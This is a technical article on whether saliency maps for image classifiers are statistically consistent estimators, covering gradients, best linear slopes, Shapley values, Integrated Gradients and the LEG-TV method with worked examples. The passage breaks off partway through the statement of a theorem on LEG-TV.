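# Statistical consistency as a test for saliency methods

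## Saliency maps, estimators and statistical consistency

A saliency map for one prediction of an image classifier gives each pixel of the input image a score, meant to express how much the classifier's output depends on that pixel. An estimator is a procedure that approximates an unknown quantity from data, and it is statistically consistent if it converges to the true value as the amount of data grows. Many saliency maps are computed by random sampling, so a map made from a few thousand random trials is an estimate. One can then ask what it converges to as the number of trials grows, and how close it already is.

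MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, consists of images 28 pixels wide and 28 high, so each image is a list of 784 brightness values between 0 and 255. A classifier for these images is a function that takes the 784 values, passes them through layers of arithmetic and returns a probability for each of the ten digits. During training, an optimisation procedure adjusts the constants in that arithmetic, called weights, until the outputs fit the labels of the example images. The weights then stay fixed, so f(x), the probability that image x is a 9, is deterministic and always has the same value for the same image. The function is hard to understand because of its size, since nobody can tell from reading millions of weights which pixels mattered for a given image.

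### Gradients and random perturbations

One way to score pixels is by the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) starts from a linear classifier, whose score for a class is a weighted sum of the pixel values, so the size of each weight is the importance of its pixel. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it near any given image, and the coefficients of that function are these derivatives. The saliency map is their absolute value (for a colour image, the largest across the colour channels), so a high score marks a pixel where a small change moves the class score a lot. Computing the map takes one pass of backpropagation, the chain-rule calculation also used in training, but requires access to the network's weights.

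The alternative is to change the image and watch the output. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) did this by covering portions of the image and recording how the classifier responded. *RISE* (2018) made the covering random. The method draws a large number of masks, each of which blanks out some cells of a coarse grid, enlarges them to the size of the image, and runs the network once on every masked copy. A pixel scores highly if the class probability tends to be high when the mask leaves it visible. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) writes out the quantity behind this average. Apart from a complication due to the enlargement, the score of pixel i approximates

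$$a_i = \mathbb{E}\left[f(x \odot M) \mid M_i = 1\right],$$

the mean prediction over random masks M that keep pixel i, where x ⊙ M is the masked image. A grid of only 50 cells allows about 10^15 different masks, so a sample has to stand in for the full average. Each run of the network on a changed image is a model evaluation, and the rule for drawing the changes is the perturbation distribution.

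In *Statistically Consistent Saliency Estimation*, Luo, Barut and Jin (2021) complained that most saliency methods are heuristics built to have certain desirable qualities, and that for every method they surveyed, it was unclear what quantity the map estimates or whether it can do so consistently. They proposed the linearly estimated gradient (LEG), the best linear approximation to the model under a chosen perturbation distribution, and proved that one of their estimators converges to it. Their claim about every surveyed method is too strong, because the survey includes the Shapley-based method of Lundberg and Lee (2017), from *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, which has an exact formula for its target.

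### A classifier with one pixel

The statistical terms are easiest to define using a made-up classifier of single-pixel images. Let x be the pixel's brightness relative to mid-grey, and let f(x) be the probability of the class "bright". This probability is 0 up to x = −1, rises linearly to 1 at x = 1, and stays there. The image to explain is mid-grey, x₀ = 0, where f is 0.5. A user who can run the classifier but cannot see its formula wants to know how strongly the output depends on the pixel near x₀.

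The **estimand** is the fixed, precisely defined quantity that the user is after. Suppose the perturbations z come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ² = 1, and the user wants the slope of the line through (x₀, f(x₀)) that best fits the output, in squared error, over all such perturbations. That slope is

$$\gamma = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[z\,(f(x_0+z)-f(x_0))\right]}{\sigma^2}.$$

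For normal perturbations, γ equals the average derivative of f over the perturbed images. The derivative is 0.5 on the ramp and 0 elsewhere, and z lands on the ramp with probability 0.683, so γ is a fixed number, 0.341.

The **estimator** is the procedure that approximates γ from n model evaluations. It draws n perturbations, runs the classifier on each, and replaces the expectation by an average:

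$$\hat\gamma_n = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{z_i\,(f(x_0+z_i)-f(x_0))}{\sigma^2}.$$

This is the basic estimator of Luo and colleagues, reduced to one pixel. Two users with different random draws get different estimates. The **bias** is the difference between the average estimate over all possible draws and the estimand, and is zero here. The **variance** measures how widely the estimates scatter, and is 0.112/n here. Its square root, the standard error, is the typical size of the error.

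| | n = 100 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error | 0.033 | 0.0033 |
| Range that holds about 95% of runs | 0.276 to 0.407 | 0.335 to 0.348 |
| Upper bound on the chance of an error above 0.05 | 45% | 0.45% |

An estimator is **consistent** if, for any tolerance ε > 0, the probability that the estimate misses the estimand by more than ε goes to zero as n grows. Statisticians call this convergence in probability. This estimator is consistent because its bias is zero and its variance shrinks towards zero. A biased estimator can also be consistent if its bias shrinks towards zero. For example, if the user multiplies the estimate by n/(n + 10), the average is too low at n = 100, where it is 0.310, but rises to 0.341 at n = 10,000, and the estimator remains consistent. Zero bias alone does not guarantee consistency, since an estimator that uses only the first perturbation is unbiased but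 does not become more accurate as n grows.

Consistency also depends on the estimand. The derivative of f at mid-grey is 0.5, but the same procedure converges to 0.341 as the number of evaluations grows, so it is an inconsistent estimator of that derivative.

The **rate of convergence** is the speed at which the error falls. In this example the error falls like 1/√n, so a hundred times as many evaluations give one more decimal place. For images, Luo and colleagues give the plain estimator an error of order √(p/n), where p is the number of pixels, multiplied by a factor that depends on the perturbations. With 784 pixels the square root of p is 28, so bringing the error of the whole map down to that of a single pixel takes 784 times as many evaluations. A consistency theorem describes the limit of infinitely many evaluations and does not guarantee an accurate estimate from 10,000. *Forward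 Learning for Gradient-based Black-box Saliency Map Generation* (2024) reports that a gradient estimated from 10,000 noisy copies of an image had a cosine similarity of only 11.4% with the gradient from backpropagation, where 100% means the same direction and 0 means no relation. Confining the noise to boxes a tenth of the image's size raised the figure to 38.5%. Some of the shortfall may not be sampling error, because noise of a fixed size gives an estimate of a smoothed slope and not of the derivative itself.

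That user can use a **finite-sample bound**, which limits the probability of a large error at a given n. The simplest is Chebyshev's inequality, which bounds the chance of an error above t by the variance divided by t². It gives the last row of the table, and it also implies that about 900 evaluations are enough to keep the chance of an error above 0.05 down to 5%. How tight such a bound is depends on what the user can assume about the model. The calculation above uses the figure 0.112, which depends on the unknown f. A user who knows only that the outputs lie between 0 and 1 has to use 1 instead, and then needs 8,000 evaluations for the same guarantee.

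### What the criterion demands

Anyone who calls a saliency method consistent has to state what number each pixel's score approaches, and that number must stay fixed as the sample grows. In the one-pixel case, doubling σ between the small run and the large one changes the estimand from 0.341 to 0.191, so the two runs estimate different quantities. They also have to name the source of randomness (here the draws of z) and the quantity that grows (here n), and prove convergence, which a good-looking map at n = 10,000 does not do.

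For the plain gradient, there is nothing for the consistency criterion to test, because backpropagation computes the derivative exactly, up to rounding, with no sampling. The only remaining question is whether the derivative is worth knowing.

A saliency method can pass a consistency test trivially. By the law of large numbers, an average of independent, bounded trials converges to its expectation, so any random-perturbation method of that form is a consistent estimator of that expectation. Consistency is a meaningful requirement only when researchers define the estimand on grounds other than the procedure that computes it.

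*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes the same demand of interpretability research as a whole. It argues that researchers should treat each method as a statistical estimator, state the estimand and report the uncertainty. It also distinguishes estimation error from three other problems: even the best explanation of the permitted kind may fit the model badly, several incompatible explanations may fit it equally well, or the quantity measured may not be the one the claim is about. A consistency proof addresses only estimation error. It assumes that the estimand is unique, and it does not rule out poor fit or a mismatch between the estimand and the claim. *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations* (2024) applies the same vocabulary to measuring how well AI models perform, and treats choosing an estimator and choosing how to quantify its uncertainty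 as separate steps.

### Model evaluations and training examples

So far, the network has been fixed and only the number of model evaluations has increased. The user can draw as many perturbations as the computing budget allows, and with infinitely many would learn the estimand for this particular network exactly.

But the network was itself trained on a finite sample of images. Suppose that retraining the one-pixel classifier on a fresh set of images yields a gentler ramp, with slope 0.4, from −1.25 to 1.25. The estimand is now 0.315 instead of 0.341. The difference is about eight times the standard error at n = 10,000, and more evaluations of the first network would not have revealed it. Whether the map converges as the training set grows is a separate question. Its estimand is a property of the best possible predictor, and therefore of the relation between images and labels in the world.

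*Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022) names the two kinds of error and gives formulas for them. Let m be the best possible predictor, m̂ the trained model, and g the function that extracts the property of interest from a model. Model error is the distance between g(m) and g(m̂), and estimation error is the distance between g(m̂) and its estimate from finite evaluation data. Each has its own bias and variance. In the paper's worked example, a neural network predicts pupils' mathematics grades, and the property of interest is how the expected mathematics grade varies with the Portuguese grade. Confidence bands that account only for estimation error are narrower than bands that also account for variation from retraining, and most of the uncertainty comes from model error. The wider bands depend on the untestable assumption that the learning algorithm recovers the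 best predictor on average.

Which limit matters depends on the user's goal. An auditor checking a deployed network for faults wants to understand that network, including its quirks, so the model error does not count as an error for her. A scientist using the network to learn which features of a scan are associated with a disease needs both errors to be small. The guarantee of Luo and colleagues concerns model evaluations with the network held fixed, so it suits the auditor's purpose.

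### Other meanings of "consistency"

Statisticians have used "consistency" in the sense above since Ronald Fisher introduced it in 1922. Writers on explanation use the word in several other senses, so readers can easily mistake a claim about one kind of consistency for a claim about another.

The best known is an axiom about Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a total among the players who produced it. Lundberg and Lee treat the features of an input as the players and the model's output as the total. Write f_x(S) for the output when only the features in the set S are present. Their consistency property compares two models, f and f′. If

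$$f'_x(S) - f'_x(S \setminus \{i\}) \;\ge\; f_x(S) - f_x(S \setminus \{i\}) \quad \text{for every } S,$$

then feature i must not receive a lower score under f′ than under f. In words, a feature that contributes at least as much as before, whatever else is present, may not lose credit. Together with two further properties this singles out the Shapley values, a result that *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) restates and proves again. The axiom involves no sample and no limit. A Shapley value computed exactly satisfies it with no data at all, while estimates from a small number of random draws can break it by chance even when they come from a statistically consistent estimator.

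A second usage of "consistency" is stable output across repeated evaluations. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of 362 publications on how to evaluate explanations, defines it this way. *Fairness via Explanation Quality* (2022) measures it by explaining the same input several times and averaging the distance between the first explanation and the others. This is closer to the statistical idea, because repeated runs of a consistent estimator must get closer together as n grows. In the one-pixel example, two runs typically differ by about 0.038 at n = 100 and by about 0.004 at n = 10,000. But repeated runs reveal only variance, not bias, so agreement between them does not show that an estimator is consistent. For example, a procedure that returned a blank map every time would have perfectly stable output.

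Producing similar maps for similar inputs is a separate property, which Dembinsky and colleagues call continuity and others call stability or robustness. A correct map may well lack it. For example, the derivative of the one-pixel classifier is 0.5 at brightness 0.99 and 0 at 1.01, so an accurate estimate of the derivative has to jump between two images that look the same.

Finally, people call explanations consistent when different methods agree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use such tools. Of these, 22 said they almost always use more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. One measure of agreement the paper proposes is the share of top-k features that two explanations have in common. Low agreement need not mean that either method is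 a bad estimator. For example, at mid-grey the derivative of the one-pixel classifier is 0.5 and the best-fitting slope is 0.341, and estimating both with a billion evaluations would not close that gap.

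## The quantity a saliency map is meant to estimate

That gap exists because the two scores estimate different quantities. Users of saliency maps usually ask which pixels mattered for a prediction, and researchers have turned that question into at least five quantities. The gradient and the best linear slope describe how the output responds to changes around the image. The Shapley value and Integrated Gradients divide the difference between the output for this image and the output for a reference input, the baseline. The smallest sufficient set contains the fewest pixels that are enough to keep the prediction.

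### Five candidate estimands

Let f be the trained model and x an input with p features. The **gradient**, ∂f/∂xᵢ at x, needs no baseline or perturbation distribution, but it only describes the effect of infinitely small changes, so it can be zero for a feature that made a large difference to the output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, although moving x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

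The **best linear slope** is the LEG of Luo and colleagues. For a perturbation distribution F it is

$$\gamma(f,x,F)=\arg\min_{g}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim F}\left[\left(f(x+z)-f(x)-g^{\top}z\right)^2\right].$$

If f is smooth near x, γ approaches the gradient as F shrinks to a point. Changing F changes the estimand, just as changing σ did in the one-pixel example.

The **Shapley value** of feature i depends on the value function v(S), the output with only the features in S present:

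$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(p-|S|-1)!}{p!}\left[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\right],$$

where N is the set of all features. This is the average change in output when feature i arrives, if the features arrive one at a time in random order. The formula leaves open what an absent feature is. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list three common answers. The analyst can set absent features to their values in a single baseline input, average over values drawn from a reference distribution (the marginal version), or average over the values they take in the data when the present features have their observed values (the conditional version).

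The marginal and conditional versions can disagree about a feature that the model ignores. Suppose f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, and the two features are always equal in the data and are 0 or 1 equally often. At the input (1, 1), the marginal version gives x₁ a score of 0.5 and x₂ a score of 0. The conditional version gives each of them 0.25, because x₁ can be inferred from x₂. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019), by Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, argued that the marginal version is preferable because the conditional one confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland favored the conditional version for risk management, because the marginal version runs the model on combinations of values that never occur.

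**Integrated Gradients**, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, averages the gradient along the straight line from a baseline x′ to x, and multiplies by the distance travelled:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x;x')=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\left(x'+\alpha(x-x')\right)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. For f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ at (1, 1), Sarpong and Commey calculate scores of (½, ½) from the baseline (0, 0), and scores of (0, 1) from the baseline (1, 0). Only x₂ differs between (1, 0) and (1, 1), so it gets all the credit.

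The **smallest sufficient set** is the smallest S for which v(S) stays within a chosen tolerance of f(x). It also depends on how the analyst fills in the absent features, and there may be more than one. For f = max(x₁, x₂) at (1, 1), with absent features set to 0, either feature alone keeps the output at 1. The smallest sufficient set is not identifiable in this case, because no number of model evaluations can single out one of the two sets.

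Sundararajan and colleagues use the function min(x₁, x₂) to show that Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value can differ even with the same baseline. The input is (1, 3) and the baseline is (0, 0). The table also includes the other three estimands.

| Estimand for min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 0 |
| Best linear slope, independent normal noise of variance 1 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
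| Shapley value, baseline (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline (0, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Smallest sufficient set, absent features set to 0 | included | included |

The smaller feature, x₁, sets the output, so the gradient assigns it all the credit. With noise, x₂ is the smaller one about 8% of the time and gets that share of the slope. Setting either feature to 0 makes the output 0, so the Shapley value splits the credit evenly and the smallest set must contain both. All five rows are correct. Sundararajan and colleagues, who introduced Integrated Gradients, call a preference between it and the Shapley value here "somewhat subjective".

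### Feature selection as maximum likelihood

*Explainability as statistical inference* (Senetaire, Garreau and colleagues, 2022) treats the search for a small sufficient set as a conventional statistical problem. Its framework, LEX, adds a second neural network, the selector, which takes an image and gives each pixel a probability of being kept. The procedure draws a random mask from these probabilities, fills in the dropped pixels, runs the classifier on the result, and averages the predictions over many masks. Training adjusts the selector to maximise the likelihood of a set of target labels, minus a penalty equal to λ times a measure of how many pixels the mask keeps. The saliency map is each pixel's probability of being kept.

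The selector's estimand depends on the source of the target labels. It is the smallest set of pixels that reproduces the classifier's prediction if the labels are the classifier's own outputs on the complete image, or the smallest set that predicts the truth if they are the true labels. An auditor needs the classifier's outputs as targets.

Senetaire and colleagues say that LEX inherits the properties of the inference method used to train it, such as the consistency of maximum likelihood. Maximum likelihood is consistent if the model is correctly specified, the data determine its parameters uniquely, and the optimiser finds the maximum, but none of these conditions can be taken for granted with neural networks. The sample that has to grow is the set of training images, not the set of evaluations around a single image as in Luo and colleagues' theorem.

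The likelihood alone does not define a smallest set either because, as the paper notes, the selector can keep every pixel if there is no penalty. The estimand therefore depends on λ, or on a fixed share of pixels to keep, and on the rule for filling in the rest. Senetaire and colleagues tested that rule on synthetic data in which five of eleven features determine the label. The selector always kept five features, and they replaced the others with a constant, which they varied from −10 to 9. Selection became much worse when the constant lay outside the range −1 to 1. The choice does not always matter this much, since constant and random fill-ins did about equally well at detecting smiles in photographs of faces. In all these experiments, they trained the selector and classifier together on true labels, so the results do not test whether LEX recovers the features that a fixed classifier uses.

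### One function, three answers

The estimands can disagree in sign even for a model with one input. Let f(x) = x³ − x, with input x = 0. The function decreases for x between about −0.58 and 0.58 and increases everywhere else.

The gradient is 3x² − 1, which is −1 at x = 0. For the best linear slope under normal noise z with mean 0 and variance v, use the facts that E[z²] = v and E[z⁴] = 3v²:

$$\gamma=\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[z\,(z^3-z)\right]}{v}=\frac{3v^2-v}{v}=3v-1.$$

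This is close to −1 for small v, zero at v = 1/3 and positive for larger v, because wide noise mostly samples the parts of the curve that rise. At v = 1 the slope is 2. Integrated Gradients from the baseline −2 gives f(0) − f(−2) = 0 − (−6) = 6. The Shapley value from that baseline is also 6, because there is only one feature.

Integrated Gradients measures a total change in output, while the gradient measures change per unit of input, so their sizes are not comparable. Their signs still differ when both are expressed as slopes. Dividing the total change of 6 by the distance from −2 to 0 gives an average slope of 3, whereas the slope at 0 is −1.

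Each of the three numbers has a consistent estimator. For the slope, it is the average of z·f(z)/v over n draws, as in the one-pixel classifier. For the gradient, it is the same average, but with a noise variance that shrinks as n grows. Here v = 1/√n, which gives a bias of 3/√n that goes to zero as n grows. For Integrated Gradients, it is the average derivative at n random points between −2 and 0, multiplied by 2.

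| Estimand | True value | Average estimate, n = 10,000 | Range that holds about 95% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient at 0 | −1 | −0.97 | −1.00 to −0.94 |
| Best linear slope, v = 1 | 2 | 2.00 | 1.83 to 2.17 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline −2 | 6 | 6.00 | 5.86 to 6.14 |

Larger samples only make the disagreement more certain. Consistency relates an estimator to an estimand, so it can show that a procedure approaches 2, but it gives no reason to prefer 2 to −1 or 6. Similarly, the sample mean of incomes is consistent for the population mean and the sample median for the population median, but whether a government should publish the mean or the median depends on what the figure is for. *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (2024) makes this comparison for explanations in general, arguing that explanation algorithms compute statistics of functions, whether or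 not anyone has a use for those statistics.

Consistency can still rule out some estimands, given the data a user has. The conditional Shapley value depends on the distribution of the data, so model evaluations alone cannot determine it. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output score backwards through the network by fixed rules, and Sundararajan and colleagues point out that it can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function. Two such networks have identical evaluations, so no procedure that uses only evaluations can be consistent for the scores of both.

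### How recent work states the estimand

Sarpong and Commey classify attribution methods by five choices: the value function, the reference, the path from the reference to the input, the perturbation distribution, and the conservation rule that some methods use to pass a score back through the layers. They argue that every method relies on assumptions, and they propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them. They also endorse an earlier recommendation that any paper reporting Shapley scores should state which Shapley value it computes.

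They also argue that when two methods disagree, asking which is correct is usually ill-posed, because the answer depends on which axioms one prefers. This holds for exact scores, but when scores are estimated from a few hundred random masks, the disagreement may just be sampling error. To tell whether it is, a user has to know what each method converges to and how fast.

*Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) defines an estimand as a quantity that would answer the question of interest if one could compute it exactly. It distinguishes the quantity a claim requires from the quantity the evidence identifies. An appendix table lists the implicit estimands of five families of interpretability methods. The entry for feature attribution is local sensitivity of the output to the input, or marginal contribution relative to a baseline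 or perturbation distribution that the analyst defines.

That entry is too coarse for a consistency proof, since −1, 2 and 6 all fit it. The paper also classifies the evidence from feature attribution as associational because nobody intervenes on the process that generated the data. This seems too strict for a question about the model. Running the network on a changed image is an intervention on its input, and the paper's guide to causal questions counts changing a language model's prompt as an intervention.

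### Ways to choose

One answer is to let the user's task decide which quantity to estimate. *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (2026) recommends that anyone who proposes an explanation method first define the concrete problem it addresses. In its survey of researchers, 24 mentions of feature attribution were spread over 16 different methods. Some tasks do determine the quantity. An engineer who knows that a sensor has normal noise of variance 1, and wants to know how the output tends to move with that noise, needs the best linear slope with v = 1. A bank that has to explain why an applicant scored lower than a typical customer needs a baseline method with the typical customer as the baseline. For benchmarks, *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) similarly fixes a definition of importance, based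 on interventions, before it compares methods. A method with a different estimand can then score badly even if its estimates are exact.

Many tasks are too vague to determine which quantity a saliency map should estimate. A doctor who asks which part of a scan the network relied on has not specified a noise variance, and in the cubic example the sign depends on that variance.

Another reply is to list the properties any good score should have and see which estimand satisfies them. Sundararajan and colleagues do this for Integrated Gradients. They generalise it to path methods, which integrate the gradient along any path from the baseline to the input, and argue that only path methods satisfy four axioms, including completeness. Among path methods, only Integrated Gradients always gives equal scores to interchangeable features with equal values. But weighted averages of path methods also satisfy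 the four axioms, and *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* notes that some of these averages treat interchangeable features equally too. One of them is the Shapley value with a single baseline, so these axioms do not determine whether the scores in the min(x₁, x₂) example should be (1, 0) or (½, ½). *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) gives other sets of axioms that do single out Integrated Gradients.

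Even a perfect uniqueness theorem of this kind would not determine which baseline to use. In the cubic example, Integrated Gradients satisfies the same axioms with baselines of −2, 2 and 1, but gives scores of 6, −6 and 0 respectively. The axioms also partly presuppose what the user wants to know. Completeness requires scores that add up to the difference in output from a baseline, which rules out the gradient and the best linear slope. A user who wants to know how the output responds to small changes has no reason to require this. Axioms are more useful for choosing among methods once the user has decided to explain a difference from a baseline.

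The remaining option is to report several estimands, each with its name and settings. For the cubic, a plot of 3v − 1 against v is more informative than any single score because it shows that small changes push the output in one direction and large ones in the other. Joshi and colleagues similarly ask for checks of whether a result holds under other baselines and interventions. For an image, though, every extra setting adds another map, and a user with a dozen maps can pick the one that confirms what they already believed. Fixing the list of estimands before looking at any maps would reduce that risk.

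## The linearly estimated gradient and its consistency proof

Luo and colleagues chose one of these estimands, the best linear slope (the LEG), partly because the gradient at a single image is often too noisy to be useful. They give two estimators for it. The first is a plain average over random perturbations, which converges slowly for large images. The second, LEG-TV, uses the expectation that neighbouring pixels mostly have similar scores, and Theorem 1 bounds its error. The proof, in a supplement, does not quite match the printed theorem, but a repaired version still shows that LEG-TV is consistent under one extra condition on the noise.

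### A formula for the LEG

Let the image x₀ have p₁ rows and p₂ columns, so p = p₁p₂ pixels. An analyst adds a random perturbation z with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ. The diagonal entries of Σ are the variances of the noise on each pixel, and the other entries are the covariances between the noise on different pixels. Let y = f(x₀ + z) − f(x₀) be the resulting change in output. The output f can be a class probability or the difference between two, such as the probability of a 9 minus the probability of a 7, so f lies between −1 and 1 and y lies between −2 and 2.

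To find the LEG, expand the mean squared error that it minimises:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(y-g^{\top}z)^2\right]=\mathbb{E}[y^2]-2g^{\top}\mathbb{E}[zy]+g^{\top}\Sigma g.$$

The last term uses E[zzᵀ] = Σ, which holds because z has mean zero. Setting the derivative with respect to g to zero gives Σg = E[zy], so the LEG is

$$\gamma^*=\Sigma^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}\left[z\,(f(x_0+z)-f(x_0))\right].$$

If the noise varies in every direction, Σ is positive definite and the quadratic has exactly one minimum, so the LEG is identifiable. For a single pixel, the LEG is given by the formula from the one-pixel classifier.

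The factor Σ⁻¹ corrects for correlated noise. Suppose the output rises by 0.1 for each unit of brightness in one pixel and does not depend on a second pixel, and the noise on each pixel has variance 1, with correlation 0.9 between the two. Then E[zy] is (0.1, 0.09), because the second pixel tends to brighten when the first does. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives (0.1, 0), which is the output's actual dependence on each pixel.

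Luo, Barut and Jin print the definition with x₀ − x where the derivation here has x − x₀, with x = x₀ + z. Taken literally, their definition gives −γ*, so every pixel that raises the score would get a negative value. Their derivation, in *Supplementary Materials for Statistically Consistent Saliency Estimation*, starts from the printed definition but drops a minus sign when substituting z, and so reaches the correct formula. Both estimators use that formula, so the sign error in the definition does not affect them.

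### The plain average

As in the one-pixel case, the plain estimator replaces the expectation by an average over n random perturbations:

$$\hat b=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_i z_i,\qquad \hat\gamma=\Sigma^{-1}\hat b.$$

The analyst chose the noise and so knows its covariance Σ exactly, whereas ordinary regression has to estimate the covariance of its inputs. The gradient estimate is again unbiased and consistent.

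The estimate converges slowly for whole images. In the error rate that Luo and colleagues give, √(p/n) is multiplied by 1/λ_min(Σ), where p is the number of pixels, n is the number of samples, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise. Its smallest eigenvalue, λ_min(Σ), is the variance of the noise in the direction where it varies least. The √p arises because each pixel contributes its own sampling error, and the squares of these p errors add up.

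A direct calculation gives a milder dependence on the noise. If |y| is never larger than B, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat\gamma-\gamma^*\|_2^2\;\le\;\frac{B^2}{n}\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^{-1})\;\le\;\frac{B^2\,p}{n\,\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)}.$$

Taking the square root makes the error depend on 1/√λ_min rather than 1/λ_min. For independent noise with standard deviation 0.02, this factor is 50 instead of 2,500. The factor √p remains, and it is 224 for an image of 224 × 224 pixels.

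### Penalising differences between neighbours

The plain average ignores the layout of the image. Luo and colleagues expect the important pixels to form one or more connected regions, so the map should be mostly flat, with jumps only at the edges of those regions. LEG-TV favors such a map by keeping its total variation small.

To write total variation as a formula, they use a differencing matrix D, which has one row for each pair of neighbouring pixels. For a 2 × 2 image with pixels a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, it acts on a map g as follows:

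$$Dg=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1&0&0\\0&0&1&-1\\1&0&-1&0\\0&1&0&-1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}g_a\\g_b\\g_c\\g_d\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}g_a-g_b\\g_c-g_d\\g_a-g_c\\g_b-g_d\end{pmatrix}.$$

The total variation is ‖Dg‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of these differences. D has q = 2p₁p₂ − p₁ − p₂ rows, or 1,512 for an MNIST digit.

LEG-TV is the solution of

$$\min_g\;\|Dg\|_1\quad\text{subject to}\quad\left\|D^{+\top}(\hat b-\Sigma g)\right\|_\infty\le L.$$

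The constraint measures how badly a candidate map g fits the data. By the closed form, Σγ* = E[zy], so the true LEG's residual, b̂ − Σγ*, would be zero if b̂ equaled its expectation. With finitely many evaluations, this residual is only sampling error.

D⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of D, the matrix that rebuilds a map from its differences. It cannot recover the average of the map, because adding the same number to every pixel leaves all the differences unchanged, so it returns the version whose average is zero. Its transpose converts a residual with one number per pixel into one with a number per pair of neighbours. For a residual r on the 2 × 2 image, the number for the pair (a, b) is

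$$\tfrac38(r_a-r_b)+\tfrac18(r_c-r_d).$$

The constraint requires each of these q numbers to lie between −L and L. Among all maps that satisfy this constraint, LEG-TV picks one with the smallest total variation.

Suppose the true LEG of a 2 × 2 image is 0.2 in the top row and 0 in the bottom row, and the noise is independent with variance 1, so that Σ is the identity matrix. The table uses invented sampling errors and L = 0.03. LEG-TV determines only the differences between pixel scores, so its row in the table uses the average score from the plain estimate.

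| | a | b | c | d | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True LEG | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.40 |
| Plain estimate | 0.230 | 0.180 | 0.020 | −0.010 | 0.48 |
| LEG-TV | 0.178 | 0.178 | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.29 |

LEG-TV finds the right shape, two flat rows with one edge between them, but it makes the jump too small, 0.145 instead of 0.2, because the objective favors small jumps and the constraint allows them. With only four pixels, this shrinkage adds more error than the smoothing removes, so the total error is slightly larger than that of the plain estimate. Smoothing helps more on a large image, where thousands of small errors would otherwise add up.

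The problem is a linear program because auxiliary variables can turn every absolute value into linear inequalities. Luo and colleagues solved it for a 28 × 28 image in less than three seconds on an eight-core PC, using commercial software. Solving it requires only b̂ from the network, so the owner of a private model could compute b̂ and release it with the prediction, without revealing the output for each perturbed image.

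### The constraint as a confidence set

The threshold L must be large enough that the true LEG, γ*, satisfies the constraint with high probability despite sampling error. The maps that satisfy the constraint then form a confidence set for γ*. This method, from Fan's *Features of Big Data and sparsest solution in high confidence set*, works for many problems with more unknowns than the data can easily determine. It uses the data to build a set that contains the truth with high probability, then takes the sparsest member. Fan measures sparsity by the sum of the absolute coefficients, while LEG-TV uses the sum of the absolute differences.

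L controls how much the estimate departs from the plain average. Luo and colleagues show that at L = 0, LEG-TV returns the plain estimate plus an arbitrary constant, provided that every row of Σ has the same sum. When L is large enough, a flat map meets the constraint, and LEG-TV returns it because its total variation is zero. A useful L lies between these extremes and decreases with the sampling error.

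The arbitrary constant appears because the program does not determine the average of the map. Adding the same number to every entry of the map leaves Dg unchanged and, if the rows of Σ have equal sums, also leaves the constraint unchanged. The maps (0.2, 0.2, 0, 0) and (0, 0, −0.2, −0.2) are therefore equivalent under the program. In the first, the top row raises the score and the bottom row is irrelevant, while in the second, the top row is irrelevant and the bottom row lowers the score.

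The plain estimate can supply the missing average. This adds little error because the average is a single number. If λ is the common row sum of Σ, the error in the average adds at most about B/√(λn) to the error of the whole map, however many pixels there are.

### Theorem 1

The theorem involves three quantities besides n and p. The number s counts the non-zero entries of Dγ*, that is, the pairs of neighbours between which the true map jumps. In the 2 × 2 example s is 2. The constant C_d is the smallest positive singular value of D, which says how small the differences of a map can be when the map itself, after subtracting its average, is not small. The third, κ, measures how well the noise reveals errors in the differences. For S, the set of pairs where the true map jumps, and Sᶜ, all the other pairs, it is

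$$\kappa=\inf_{\Delta}\frac{\Delta^{\top}D^{+\top}\Sigma D^{+}\Delta}{\|\Delta\|_2^2}\quad\text{over}\quad\|\Delta_S\|_1\ge\|\Delta_{S^c}\|_1,\quad U_2^{\top}\Delta=0.$$

Here Δ is an error in the differences. The condition U₂ᵀΔ = 0 means that the differences cancel around every closed loop of pixels, as the differences of an actual map must. In the 2 × 2 image, (a − b) + (b − d) + (d − c) + (c − a) = 0. The paper's Assumption 1 is that κ > 0.

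Luo and colleagues set

$$L=\sqrt{\frac{2\|D^+\|_1\log(p_1p_2/\epsilon)}{n}},$$

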